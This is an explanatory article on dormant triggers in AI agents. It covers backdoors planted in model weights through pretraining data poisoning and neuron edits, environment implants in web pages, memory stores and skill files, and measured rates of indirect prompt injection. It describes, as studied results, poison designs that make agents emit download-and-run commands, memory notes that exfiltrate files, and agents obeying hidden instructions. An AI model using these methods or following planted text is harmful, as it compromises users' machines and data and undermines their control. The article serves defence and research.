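# Dormant triggers for AI agents, planted in model weights or in the environment

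## What a dormant trigger is and where it can be stored

A dormant trigger is a condition that someone sets up in advance to switch an AI agent from its normal behaviour to behaviour an attacker chose. Until the condition occurs, the compromised agent does its job normally. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a large language model using tools in a loop. The agent reads a request, runs a command or opens a web page, takes in the result and picks the next step. Before there were such agents, an attacker could poison the training pictures of an image classifier so that a small patch on a photo caused a wrong label. In an agent, the trigger causes an action on somebody's machine instead.

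In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on web text containing a small share of poisoned documents, then turned the models into command-line agents. The agents handled ordinary requests properly, but when a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic", they could respond with a command to download and run a script from an attacker's server. The attacker doesn't need to insert the trigger into a request, because such paths occur naturally on the target company's machines.

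In the other case, the trigger is in the environment, and nobody has to tamper with the model. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two smaller sources for instructions addressed to AI systems. They confirmed about 15,400 on about 11,700 pages. Around 70% were in places that browsers don't display, such as page comments, metadata and the headers that a server sends before the page. Many were pranks or attempts to keep scrapers away. Others were meant to make hiring software favour a candidate, and a few were meant to obtain secrets.

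### Trigger, implant and payload

Each attack has three parts. The *trigger* is the condition that switches the behaviour on. The *payload* is the behaviour the attacker wants. The *implant* is the stored rule that connects the two. In the file-path case, the trigger is the path, the payload is the download command, and the implant is an association somewhere in the model's parameters. In the web-page case, the implant is a piece of text, the payload is whatever the attacker requests in that text, and the trigger is an agent reading it.

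A trigger may do nothing without an implant. Hu and colleagues checked this by giving the same path-bearing requests to models they had trained without poison, and those models never produced the command. It matters more to a defender that deleting the email or request that set an agent off leaves the implant in place, so another trigger can activate it. The trigger and the implant can also come from different people. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that someone who did not plant a rule can discover its trigger later and use it.

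A trigger can be a rare character string, but it can also be something ordinary, such as a date, a combination of two or three common technical terms, the name of a connected tool, or a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) sorts triggers by where they arrive. A query trigger is in the user's request, for instance the name of a code repository. An observation trigger appears while the agent is working, for instance a server name in the output of a test run. An agent can therefore start a task normally and switch to the planted behavior partway through, even though the user never typed the trigger.

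### One formula for both kinds

Matsuoka expresses the shared structure as a conditional policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that changes with a condition. With *s* as shorthand for the agent's whole situation, made up of *x*, *e*, *m* and *h*, it fits on one line:

$$
p_\theta(a \mid s) = T(s)\, p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - T(s)\bigr)\, p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s)
$$

The left side is the probability that the whole system takes action *a* in that situation. The action may be a sentence, a shell command or an outgoing email. *T* is the trigger written as a yes-or-no test. When *T* = 1, the action comes from the malicious distribution, and otherwise it comes from the benign one. Because these are probabilities, a trigger makes the payload likely but not certain, so experiments report the share of trials in which the payload appeared. The attacker wants the payload to appear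 often when *T* = 1, the agent to work normally when *T* = 0, and the trigger to fire by accident very rarely. The remaining letters stand for the parts of an agent.

**The model's parameters, θ,** are the numbers, also called weights, that training sets. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, much of it from the public web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent. Hu and colleagues used a typical sequence: supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates good example answers; preference training, which favours better answers over worse ones; and reinforcement learning, which rewards completed tasks. Outsiders can influence pretraining by publishing text, but developers usually curate the post-training data privately.

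**The current input, x,** is the user's request and the conversation around it. It reaches the model through the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account when producing its next output. When a long task fills the window, some agents use what Anthropic calls compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and continues in a new window that starts with the summary. A planted sentence can pass into the summary, so compaction is not the same as clearing the context.

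**The state of the environment, e,** includes tool descriptions, tool results and retrieved documents. Tools let the agent run code, search, or send messages. Retrieval brings outside text into the context window, either by searching a database for passages similar to the request or by keeping a link or file path and loading its contents when the task needs them. The developer's instructions and a stranger's text then sit together in one stream of natural language, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that the agent processes, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

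**m, persistent memory or configuration.** Many assistants save notes in one session and read them in another. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs. In one, the model calls a tool to save a note. In the other, a separate program monitors the conversation and selects what to save. In both designs, a later session retrieves the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input.

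**The harness, h,** is the software around the model. According to Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, it stands between model output and outside action, keeps state between model calls, restricts which actions are allowed, and holds memory and recovery outside the model. It also supplies the credentials. The model only outputs text, and the harness extracts an action from that text and carries it out. Zeng and colleagues note that a payload has no effect if the harness does not recognise its format. The same malicious command therefore needs different wording for each harness.

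### Where an implant can sit

Nothing in the formula fixes the location of the rule. A *weight backdoor* holds it mainly in θ. An *environment implant* produces the same switch through *e*, *m* or *h* while the model's weights stay as the developer released them. (Liu reserves "environment" for the world of files, websites and databases in which an agent works, and treats the harness as a separate layer. An environment implant can be in either.)

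Neither wiping the conversation nor swapping the model works against every dormant trigger. The table is based on the reset that Matsuoka assigns to each location.

| Location of the implant | Does clearing the context remove it? | Does replacing the model remove it? | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and adapters | No | Yes, if the new model does not derive from the compromised one | Install a known-good version and withdraw its compromised derivatives |
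| Stored memory and retrieval databases | No | No | Rebuild the store from records of known origin |
| Skills, startup files and settings | No | No | Restore signed copies; uninstall and rebuild extensions |
| Web pages, emails and documents | Only from the current session | No | Clear the context and quarantine the source |

**Weights.** An implant in the weights is present in every copy of the model. Adapters (small sets of add-on weights), merged models and compressed versions can also carry it, so a replacement must not be derived from a compromised model. Implants usually get in through poisoned training data, but Zeng and colleagues produced a working one in an eight-billion-parameter model by rewriting seven neurons, with no training run. A model download also includes other files, such as the template that formats each conversation, and a rule hidden in one of them remains if only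 the weights are replaced.

**Stored memory and retrieval databases.** Here the rule is ordinary text, or an example for the agent to imitate, in a store that the agent consults. A new model connected to the old store reads the same notes, though it may be less likely to act on them. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a false note that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The note does not look like an attack, and it has no effect until somebody exports a file.

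**Skills and settings.** A skill is a reusable file of instructions for some kind of task. Coding agents also read project files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, that set out how to work in a given codebase. Liu values these files because the people responsible for a task can read them and change the agent's behaviour by editing text, without retraining. An attacker who can edit the file can change the agent's behaviour just as easily. Clearing the context is a particularly weak defence here, because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads CLAUDE.md at the start of each session and so loads the implant again. If many machines get a skill from the same update channel, a single bad version reaches all of them.

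A trigger can be stored in an ordinary web page or email. Clearing an agent's context removes the agent's copy, but the original stays online or in the mailbox, and the next agent to open it reads the same text, whatever model it runs on. If the first agent saved any of the text to memory before its session ended, the trigger also persists there after the context is cleared.

Conventional malware in a model package is a separate problem. It runs as normal code when someone loads the file and needs no decision by the model. Existing software-security tools can catch it more easily than they can catch a dormant trigger.

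### A stored rule and a waiting instruction

Weight backdoors and environment implants differ in what a defender can see during an attack. A weight backdoor stores the rule inside the model and needs only a signal from outside, which can be harmless in itself. A defender who reads everything in the agent's context will find a file path or a date, but no instruction to filter out. The defender also cannot remove all such paths, because the agent needs them to do its work. An environment implant usually has to put the instruction in the context before the agent acts, because it relies on the model's general tendency to follow instructions in text. Zeng and colleagues conclude that whoever controls the context can at least try to detect and remove an injected instruction, but cannot do this with a rule stored in the parameters.

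These categories sometimes overlap. Hu and colleagues also tested a weight backdoor triggered by a rare string, which works only if the attacker plants the string somewhere the agent will read it. A note in memory can be conditional, telling the agent to do something the next time it sends an email. Such a note behaves much like a weight backdoor because the later request is innocent and the text that planted the rule may no longer be there. Some poisoned notes contain no instruction, only a false claim that the agent later relies on.

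*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li et al., 2026) offers a formal test for dormancy. It defines an interaction as one user request and everything the agent does to answer it. In a sleeper attack, the attacker's goal is not achieved in the interaction where the agent picks up the planted content, but is achieved in a later one. An injected instruction that the agent reads and obeys within one interaction fails this test, because planting and triggering happen in the same interaction.

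Matsuoka draws the line slightly differently, calling an implant *latent* if it changes how the system will act in future runs while staying inactive under ordinary conditions, and *durable* if clearing the current context does not remove it. The two accounts differ on conversation history. Li and colleagues count an instruction that stays in the history and fires on the user's next request, but Matsuoka treats text that exists only in one finite context as a passing injection. Both positions are reasonable, since the first is based on delay and the second on whether the implant survives when the context is cleared. Survival is the first property to check when cleaning up after an incident.

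By either standard, a web page whose hidden text acts at once is not a dormant implant in the agent. The agent's policy is unaltered before the visit, so inspecting it beforehand would reveal nothing. Any delay occurs while the text sits on the page waiting for an agent to read it. When Khodayari and colleagues looked up archived copies of their affected pages from a year earlier, 65.8% of the copies they could retrieve already contained an injection. This shows that such text can stay posted for a long time, but it is little evidence of how long the text goes unread, since crawlers visit pages all the time. Still, a page aimed at one particular kind of agent could stay up for years before the first such agent opens it.

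Comparing weight backdoors with environment implants requires considering how hard each is to plant, how long it lasts and how hard it is to detect, none of which is determined by where the trigger is stored. A web page is easy to publish, but the implant works only if the right agent opens the page and complies. Poisoned documents have to get past a developer's data filters, and the association the model learns from them has to survive post-training. A hidden instruction is written in plain language, so anyone can read it once they know which page to open. A weight backdoor is confined to a single set of files, but it is stored as numbers rather than readable text.

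## How poisoned training data plants a trigger in model weights

An outsider usually can't edit a developer's model files, but anyone can publish text that a developer may later train on. In data poisoning, the attacker writes documents that link a trigger to a payload and tries to get them into a training corpus. A developer who unknowingly trains on these documents stores the link in the model's weights. The finished agent may encounter the trigger much later, on a machine the attacker has never had access to.

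### From a published page to an association in the weights

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed the first part of this route for comments posted under web pages. The page has to accept text from strangers, a crawler has to copy the page, and an extraction program has to keep the comment when it reduces the page to plain text. The result then has to pass the developer's filters for length, language and quality. The overall chance of success is well under 1% per page. Text in online adverts doesn't get through at all, because it is missing from the plain text that the extraction program produces.

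A poisoned document that does get through receives the same treatment as every other document. The model processes it as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce this quantity:

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=2}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})
$$

Each term is a penalty for giving a low probability to the token that comes next. If a document puts the payload right after the trigger, training reduces the penalty by making the payload more likely in that position. Clean documents make the payload less likely everywhere else, because it almost never follows ordinary text and giving it a high probability there would increase the penalty. Together, the two kinds of document teach the model both settings of the switch *T*.

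### A number of documents instead of a percentage

Earlier experiments measured poison as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. Three of the four payloads they tried (producing gibberish, repeating the private prompt, and favouring one product or false fact over another) still had a measurable effect after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, did not. The gibberish payload also persisted when only 0.001% of the tokens were poison. But to poison 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus, an attacker would have to place a billion tokens, which is a lot of text.

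A percentage seemed a sensible unit for measuring poison because clean text should dilute it. Larger models would then be safer, since developers train them on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using training compute efficiently. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. Each poisoned document had the opening of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and a gibberish payload of several hundred random tokens. Including extra runs on half or double the data, and three random seeds for every configuration, they trained 72 models.

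Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured gibberish by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents the increase passed 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13B model's training text. The same documents made up a share more than twenty times larger of the 600M model's training text, but the effect was no stronger. In Anthropic's charts, the 7B and 13B models hardly respond to the trigger until they have processed between 100 and 125 poisoned documents, and then they change quickly, which may explain why 100 was too few.

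The pattern also held for behaviors other than gibberish. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had processed. The same was true of fine-tuning, where GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to switch language in more than 80% of triggered trials, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

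"Near-constant" means that the number of poisoned samples needed barely changes as the clean data grows, but it still depends on the payload and the details of training. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, it rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was lowered. Poisoned samples were also less effective when many of them shared a batch, the group of texts used for a single update. Souly and colleagues suspect that the association needs a certain number of successive updates to form. The figure of 250 comes from one simple payload in one kind of set-up, and other backdoors may need far more.

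Even so, the finding changed the threat model. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to poison the 13B model, which trained on 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of those tokens would have to supply 260 million, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. If the number of documents needed is fixed, doubling the corpus doesn't double the attacker's work, as it would if the attacker needed a fixed percentage, and it probably creates more places where poisoned text can get in. Data filters also have to be much better, because the few documents they miss may be enough.

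Anthropic argues that the result is less useful to attackers than it looks, because their main difficulty is getting any particular page into a corpus, and someone who could guarantee one page could make it longer. That objection would be fair if only the amount of text mattered, but the batch experiments suggest that learning the association takes many separate updates. If so, one very long page may not have the same effect as many short ones.

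The 250 documents made a base model, one fresh from pretraining, produce gibberish. Matsuoka notes that this does not prove 250 documents could install a data-stealing policy in a frontier model, which would be much larger than any model in the study. Post-training is a further obstacle. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the German-switching Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor almost disappeared. They did not test a realistic post-training sequence or a payload that makes an agent act.

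### Planting a command in an agent

Hu and colleagues tested both a year later. Their attacker can only add text to the pretraining corpus, up to 0.1% of its tokens, and does not know the model's architecture, the clean data or the chat template (the markers that separate the user's words from the model's). The researchers added the poisoned documents directly to FineWeb, a web corpus that had already been filtered, so the study assumes that poison can get into the corpus and measures only its effect once there.

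Hu and colleagues pretrained the three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The models used the Qwen3 architecture and had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. All the data used after pretraining was clean. Supervised fine-tuning used more than 140,000 examples, a little under half of them command-line or coding tasks. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, chosen for safety. Reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks with checkable results. A commercial developer would use far more data.

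The poison came in two designs. A *demonstration* is a chat transcript in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. Since the attacker can't know the real chat template, Hu and colleagues spread the transcripts over 32 other templates. A *declaration* is ordinary technical prose, such as a changelog, a forum answer or a commit message, that mentions the link between trigger and payload as a fact. For both designs, a language model wrote the documents on thousands of topics, so that the link stayed the same while the text around it varied.

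Demonstrations worked much worse than declarations, even though they look more like what the agent will later encounter. In the 4B model after all training, declarations reached 92.7% with the ordinary-path trigger, and demonstrations reached 3.2%. With the rare-string trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding, which later chat training easily overwrites, while a declaration teaches something closer to a belief. Clean post-training teaches the model to use its tools but doesn't contradict that belief, so the agent can still act on it.

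Research on implanting false facts gives this some support. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents worked best when the documents agreed with one another and stated the fact directly. Realism and the apparent credibility of the source mattered much less. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish-type poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims, which gives stated claims another advantage. Still, Hu and colleagues measured only what their models output, so their results can't show whether "belief" is the right word for what is stored.

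Poisoned demonstrations can work well when they are added at a later stage of training, such as fine-tuning. In *Malice in Agentland* (2026), a small number of poisoned demonstrations in an agent's fine-tuning data made the agent leak confidential user information with over 80% success. Fine-tuning shapes the agent's behaviour, and less clean training follows it that could weaken the poison's effect. However, the attacker has to get the demonstrations into data that developers usually guard more closely than web text.

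Hu and colleagues tested each design with two triggers. The *rare-string trigger* was a run of unusual punctuation marks. An attacker would have to deliver it in something like a support ticket or a log file. The *ordinary-string trigger* was the "anthropic" file path. The model learned the general pattern rather than a list of paths. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4B model's success rate was 92.0% on paths it had not been trained on and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents. A defender who recovered some of those documents and blocked their paths would therefore gain very little protection.

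### What survived each stage of training

Hu and colleagues tested each model on about 1,000 prompts per trigger and sampled 32 answers to each prompt. Their headline rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 answers contains the payload command. The single-attempt rate, which they give in an appendix, is the share of all answers that contain it. The table shows both rates for declarations at 0.1% poison, averaged over three training runs.

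| Model and trigger | After pretraining (1 hit in 32) | After supervised fine-tuning (1 hit in 32) | After preference training (1 hit in 32) | After reinforcement learning (1 hit in 32) | Final single-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 4B, rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 1.7B, ordinary path | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
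| 1.7B, rare string | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.6B, ordinary path | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.6B, rare string | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The backdoor is mostly invisible after pretraining and appears after supervised fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data is clean. The base model has not yet learned the chat format, so it rarely gives a usable answer to any request. Fine-tuning teaches it to answer requests with commands, and the planted association can then affect those commands. Preference training has almost no effect on how often the backdoor works, and reinforcement learning lowers that rate slightly in most cases. A developer who tested only the base model could easily miss the backdoor.

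This looks different from the Pythia result, where a short fine-tuning run nearly removed the backdoor. A plausible reason is that the Pythia examples trained directly against the payload by teaching the model to answer in English when German was the obvious choice. The clean data in the agent study had no such connection to the attacker's command. A developer who doesn't know the payload can't easily write examples against it.

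The one-in-32 measure flatters the weaker attacks. If every attempt had the same independent probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one hit would be

$$
1 - (1 - p)^{32}
$$

With *p* = 1.8%, the final rate for the 4B model and the rare string, that comes to about 44%. The measured figure was only 10.5%, so the payload must be concentrated in answers to a minority of prompts. Among prompts that produced the payload at least once, about 17% of answers contained it. For the ordinary path, the share is about 55%.

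Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for a path that appears in an organisation's daily work, but less so for a rare string that the attacker has to deliver each time, where the single-attempt rate is the better guide. In both cases, a success means that the model's output contains the command. The researchers did not run the commands, but a second model judged that 98.5% of the ordinary-path payloads and 93.7% of the rare-string ones would have worked as written.

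Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may also come from the tasks in the prompts rather than the trigger. The ordinary-path prompts were setup requests, and in a published example the user asks for a remote setup script. The rare-string prompts were file, log and disk tasks, and Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded download and install requests from them. A command that fetches and runs a script fits the setup requests far better.

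Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never misbehaved. After post-training, they produced the payload in 0.0% of answers to a standard set of 300 command-line requests. On the rare-string tasks with the string removed, the rate was at most 0.06%. Their scores on ordinary capability tests matched those of unpoisoned models. Hu and colleagues report no test of the setup requests with some other path in place of the trigger. Such a test would show how much of the 92.7% depends on the path itself.

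Success rose with model size, and the amount of training text can't explain this because it was the same for all three models. Hu and colleagues think larger models may be better at retaining a rare association through post-training, and expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend when they poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company over a rival. Clean fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but under 15% at 709 million parameters. That poison had no trigger, and ordinary fine-tuning text may weaken a general preference more than a rule that the text never activates. Both results can be right, but they make it risky to extrapolate from a 4B model to a frontier one.

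The random seed also had a large effect. With the ordinary path as the trigger, the three 1.7B runs differed only in seed but ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The 4B runs were more consistent for that trigger, at 87.9% to 96.7%, but ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% for the rare string.

### How many documents the agent attack took

It would be easy to combine the two studies and conclude that 250 documents can plant a command in an agent. The numbers do not support that. In one of the smaller tests by Hu and colleagues, 50,000 documents made up 0.01% of the 100-billion-token corpus. This gives the average length of a document, and from that the number behind the main result:

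$$
\frac{0.01\% \times 100\ \text{billion}}{50{,}000} = 200\ \text{tokens each}
\qquad
\frac{0.1\% \times 100\ \text{billion}}{200} = 500{,}000\ \text{documents}
$$

The generation procedure supports the same figure, since 20 domains with 500 topics each and 50 styles give 500,000 combinations. The main attack used about 2,000 times as many documents as the gibberish attack, but its documents were shorter, so it used about 240 times as many tokens.

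Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses, with one training run for each. All used declarations, and the rates are for the finished agent.

| Model and trigger | Documents | Share of corpus | At least 1 hit in 32 | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, rare string | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 4B, rare string | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4B, rare string | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
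| 1.7B, rare string | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 0.6B, rare string | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Five runs, 0.6B to 4B, both triggers | 250 | 0.0003% or less | 0.0% | 0.00% |

With 250 documents, the attack failed in every run, but those documents contained only about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the study by Souly and colleagues. The run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is the closest match. In that run the attack worked on 14 of 1,000 prompts, the 1.4% that Hu and colleagues cite as evidence of persistence at very low doses, and in roughly 22 of 32,000 answers. It never worked on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it is very weak.

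Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data explains the rest of the table. The same 50,000 documents gave rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the three models, and the model with the largest poisoned share had the lowest rate. Repeated runs varied too much for single runs to show where the threshold lies. It is still unknown whether a near-constant number of documents is enough for an agent payload, and if so, what that number is.

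### Triggers that the training text does not contain

In all the pretraining attacks above, the trigger and the payload appear in the corpus, so a defender who knew what to look for could search for them. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, showed that this isn't necessary. They chose a secret prompt *x* and a secret response *y*, left both out of the corpus, and looked for other texts *z* that would have a similar effect on the weights. The gradient of a text is the direction in which training on it moves the parameters, and they searched for texts that maximise the match between two gradients:

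$$
\cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x),\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\bigr)
$$

A model that trains on enough of these texts becomes more likely to give the secret response, without ever processing the secret pair. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the effect was detectable when the texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The method was designed as a defense, to let the owner of a dataset check whether somebody had trained on it. As an attack, it has serious weaknesses. It requires knowledge of the target's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and the texts it produces are so incoherent that a standard quality filter rejected them every time. The response was also only a few random tokens, and success meant that they ranked among the model's most likely predictions, which falls far short of a working command. Still, the method shows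 that searching a corpus for a known trigger can't prove that a model is clean.

A trigger can be a person's voice rather than text. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, fine-tuned speech models to misbehave when one person speaks, whatever that person says. They trained the models to tell speakers apart, then linked one voice to the payload using as little as two minutes of real recordings plus synthetic speech in the same voice. On new recordings of the target, the payload appeared 90.2% of the time in the speech-recognition model Whisper-medium and 97.0% in Parakeet, another speech-recognition model. Other speakers set it off in 1.7% and 0% of cases, respectively.

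In another version, the compromised speech model added a request for a bank transfer to the target's transcript. Ordinary agents that received these transcripts carried out the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. A written transcript doesn't reveal the trigger, because it doesn't contain the speaker's voice. But the attacker needs access to the fine-tuning process, which posting text on the web doesn't provide. Further fine-tuning on clean data also removed the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues showed, by editing neurons, that an attacker with write access to the finished weights doesn't need poisoned data.

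## How planted content reaches and steers an AI agent

An attacker who can influence neither the training data nor the weights can still write something that an agent will read later. Five things have to happen before a planted web page does harm. Someone places the text, an agent fetches the page, the text enters the model's context window, the model treats it as an instruction, and the harness carries out the action that the model requests. Once the text is online, the chance that a given task ends in harm is a product of four factors:

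$$
P(\text{fetch}) \times P(\text{context} \mid \text{fetch}) \times P(\text{comply} \mid \text{context}) \times P(\text{complete} \mid \text{comply})
$$

A low value for any one factor is enough to protect the user. Most published success rates cover only the last one or two factors, with the others assumed to be high.

### Where the chain breaks

Most injections on the web today come from site owners addressing the bots that visit their own sites. Outsiders usually can't edit a page, but they can post a comment, an issue report or a job advert, which a moderator may delete. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections they found in Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages, by who had put them there. Site operators accounted for 80.6%, outside contributors such as people advertising jobs for 17.6%, and commenters and forum users for 1.8%.

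Fetching is the step with the least evidence, because the big web scans count affected pages rather than visits by agents. Khodayari and colleagues found injections at 9,676 of the 1.2 billion addresses they took from Common Crawl, or about one in 124,000. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply beyond the 100,000th, so an agent that keeps to well-known sites will rarely encounter an injection. An attacker can make an encounter more likely by posting where a particular agent has to look, such as a support queue. A server can also recognise visiting agents and send them a different page from the one people get, which is called cloaking. A normal crawl misses cloaked pages, so the true rate is probably higher.

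The harness then converts the page into input for the model, which removes many injections. Khodayari and colleagues compared four formats: plain text without markup, the HTML source, a snapshot of the page as a browser renders it, and the raw server response. Slightly more than half of all the injections they collected were in response headers, which only the raw response includes, so an agent that reads pages in any of the other three formats never receives them.

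Format also affects whether a model follows an injection that reaches it. Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 distinct injections, each on its own page, and asked 13 models to summarise every page in all four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of the plain-text trials, 1.1% of the HTML and snapshot trials, and 0.2% of the raw-response trials. In plain text, a hidden sentence looks like any other, while HTML still shows that it came from a comment or an invisible element. The raw-response figure understates the risk because 25.8% of those trials ended in errors when the input was too long for the model.

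Small open models followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of trials, medium-sized ones in 0.6%, and large ones in 1.2%. Closed commercial models followed it in 0.6% of trials, or five outputs out of 800, from only two models. The closed models pointed out the injection in about a quarter of trials and the small open models in about a twentieth. In six cases a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway. The models had no tools, so these rates measure how often they obeyed the instruction in a summary, not how often they took harmful action. The rates may also be somewhat low, since some of the inputs probably lacked the injection.

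The best evidence on what happens after a model obeys is older. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) tested web agents on working copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and a Reddit-style forum. The attacker could write posts, issues and comments but could not alter the rest of the page. Each agent faced 84 tests, which combined 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project or adding an outsider as its owner, with two simple user tasks and two ways of delivering the attacker's instruction. Depending on the model and set-up, agents began to follow the attacker's instruction in 16% to 86% of tests but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17%.

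Most of the attacker's goals took several correct steps, and hijacked agents often clicked on the wrong thing or drifted back to the user's task. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". It is unreliable protection, since OpenAI's o1, the best of the agents they scored on ordinary web tasks, also completed the attacker's goal most often. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and agents have since become much better at long tasks, so the low completion rates probably no longer hold.

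Even when the model obeys a planted instruction, the harness can stop the agent from carrying it out. If the instruction is to delete a project, and the agent lacks the credentials or has to ask the user first, the only result is a failed request or a question the user didn't expect. The agents in WASP worked inside the user's account, so the main limit on the attacks was the agents' ability to carry them out.

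### Six classes of trap and the 86% figure

*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, sorts hostile content by which part of an agent's work it interferes with.

| Class | Target | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands sit in page code or media files, where software reads them and people don't see them |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted wording or framing leads the agent to a conclusion without any command |
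| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False records enter a retrieval database, stored memory or the examples an agent learns from |
| Behavioural control | Action | Explicit commands make the agent drop its safety rules, leak data or start a compromised sub-agent |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | A signal pushes many similar agents into harmful joint behaviour, such as a rush for one scarce resource |
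| Human-in-the-loop | The human supervisor | The agent's output exploits the supervisor's cognitive biases |

Most of the attacks that Franklin and colleagues describe take effect as soon as the agent reads the content. Dormant implants fall mainly into their cognitive state class, though an attack can belong to more than one class. Franklin and colleagues use the name *latent memory poisoning* for a stored record that looks innocuous and does harm only when the agent retrieves it in a particular later context.

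The evidence is stronger for some types of trap than for others. Franklin and colleagues describe the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical than content injection and behavioural control. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*, Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap has a documented proof of concept. These statements can both be true because a proof of concept only has to work once, under conditions the researcher chooses.

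Franklin and colleagues report that simple injections partly took over agents in up to 86% of scenarios. That figure is the highest of 13 results in *WASP*. With its browsing instructions in the system message, o1 started to follow the attacker in 72 of 84 tests and completed the attacker's task in 14. When Evtimov and colleagues put the same instructions in the developer message, a different slot for the operator's text, the rate of partial success dropped to 58%. The abstract of the published version of *WASP* also describes the 86% as partial success, and Franklin and colleagues add that full completion was much rarer.

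They cite the figure as support for attacks that hide text in a page's code, but the attacker in WASP used ordinary posts and links. The test also made several of the earlier steps easy, because it sent each agent directly to the planted page and the attacker knew what the user had asked for. When Evtimov and colleagues replaced the tailored text with a generic one, the share of tests in which the agent was diverted fell from 22.6% to 7.1% for GPT-4o and from 50.0% to 32.1% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The 86% is therefore an estimate of one factor in the chain, for one model that is now old, against an unusually well-informed attacker.

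Verma and Yadav (2025), as cited by Franklin and colleagues, found lower rates for hidden text. They put instructions into page metadata and similar elements on 280 static pages. The instructions changed models' summaries of the pages in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model.

### What is on the web now

Khodayari and colleagues collected roughly 15,400 injections, 12,075 of them from Common Crawl. The rest came from targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, which index internet-connected servers, so they add variety but can't show how common injections are. Browsers never display 70% of the injections, and including those hidden by page styling, such as text coloured to match the background, raises the hidden share to about 87%.

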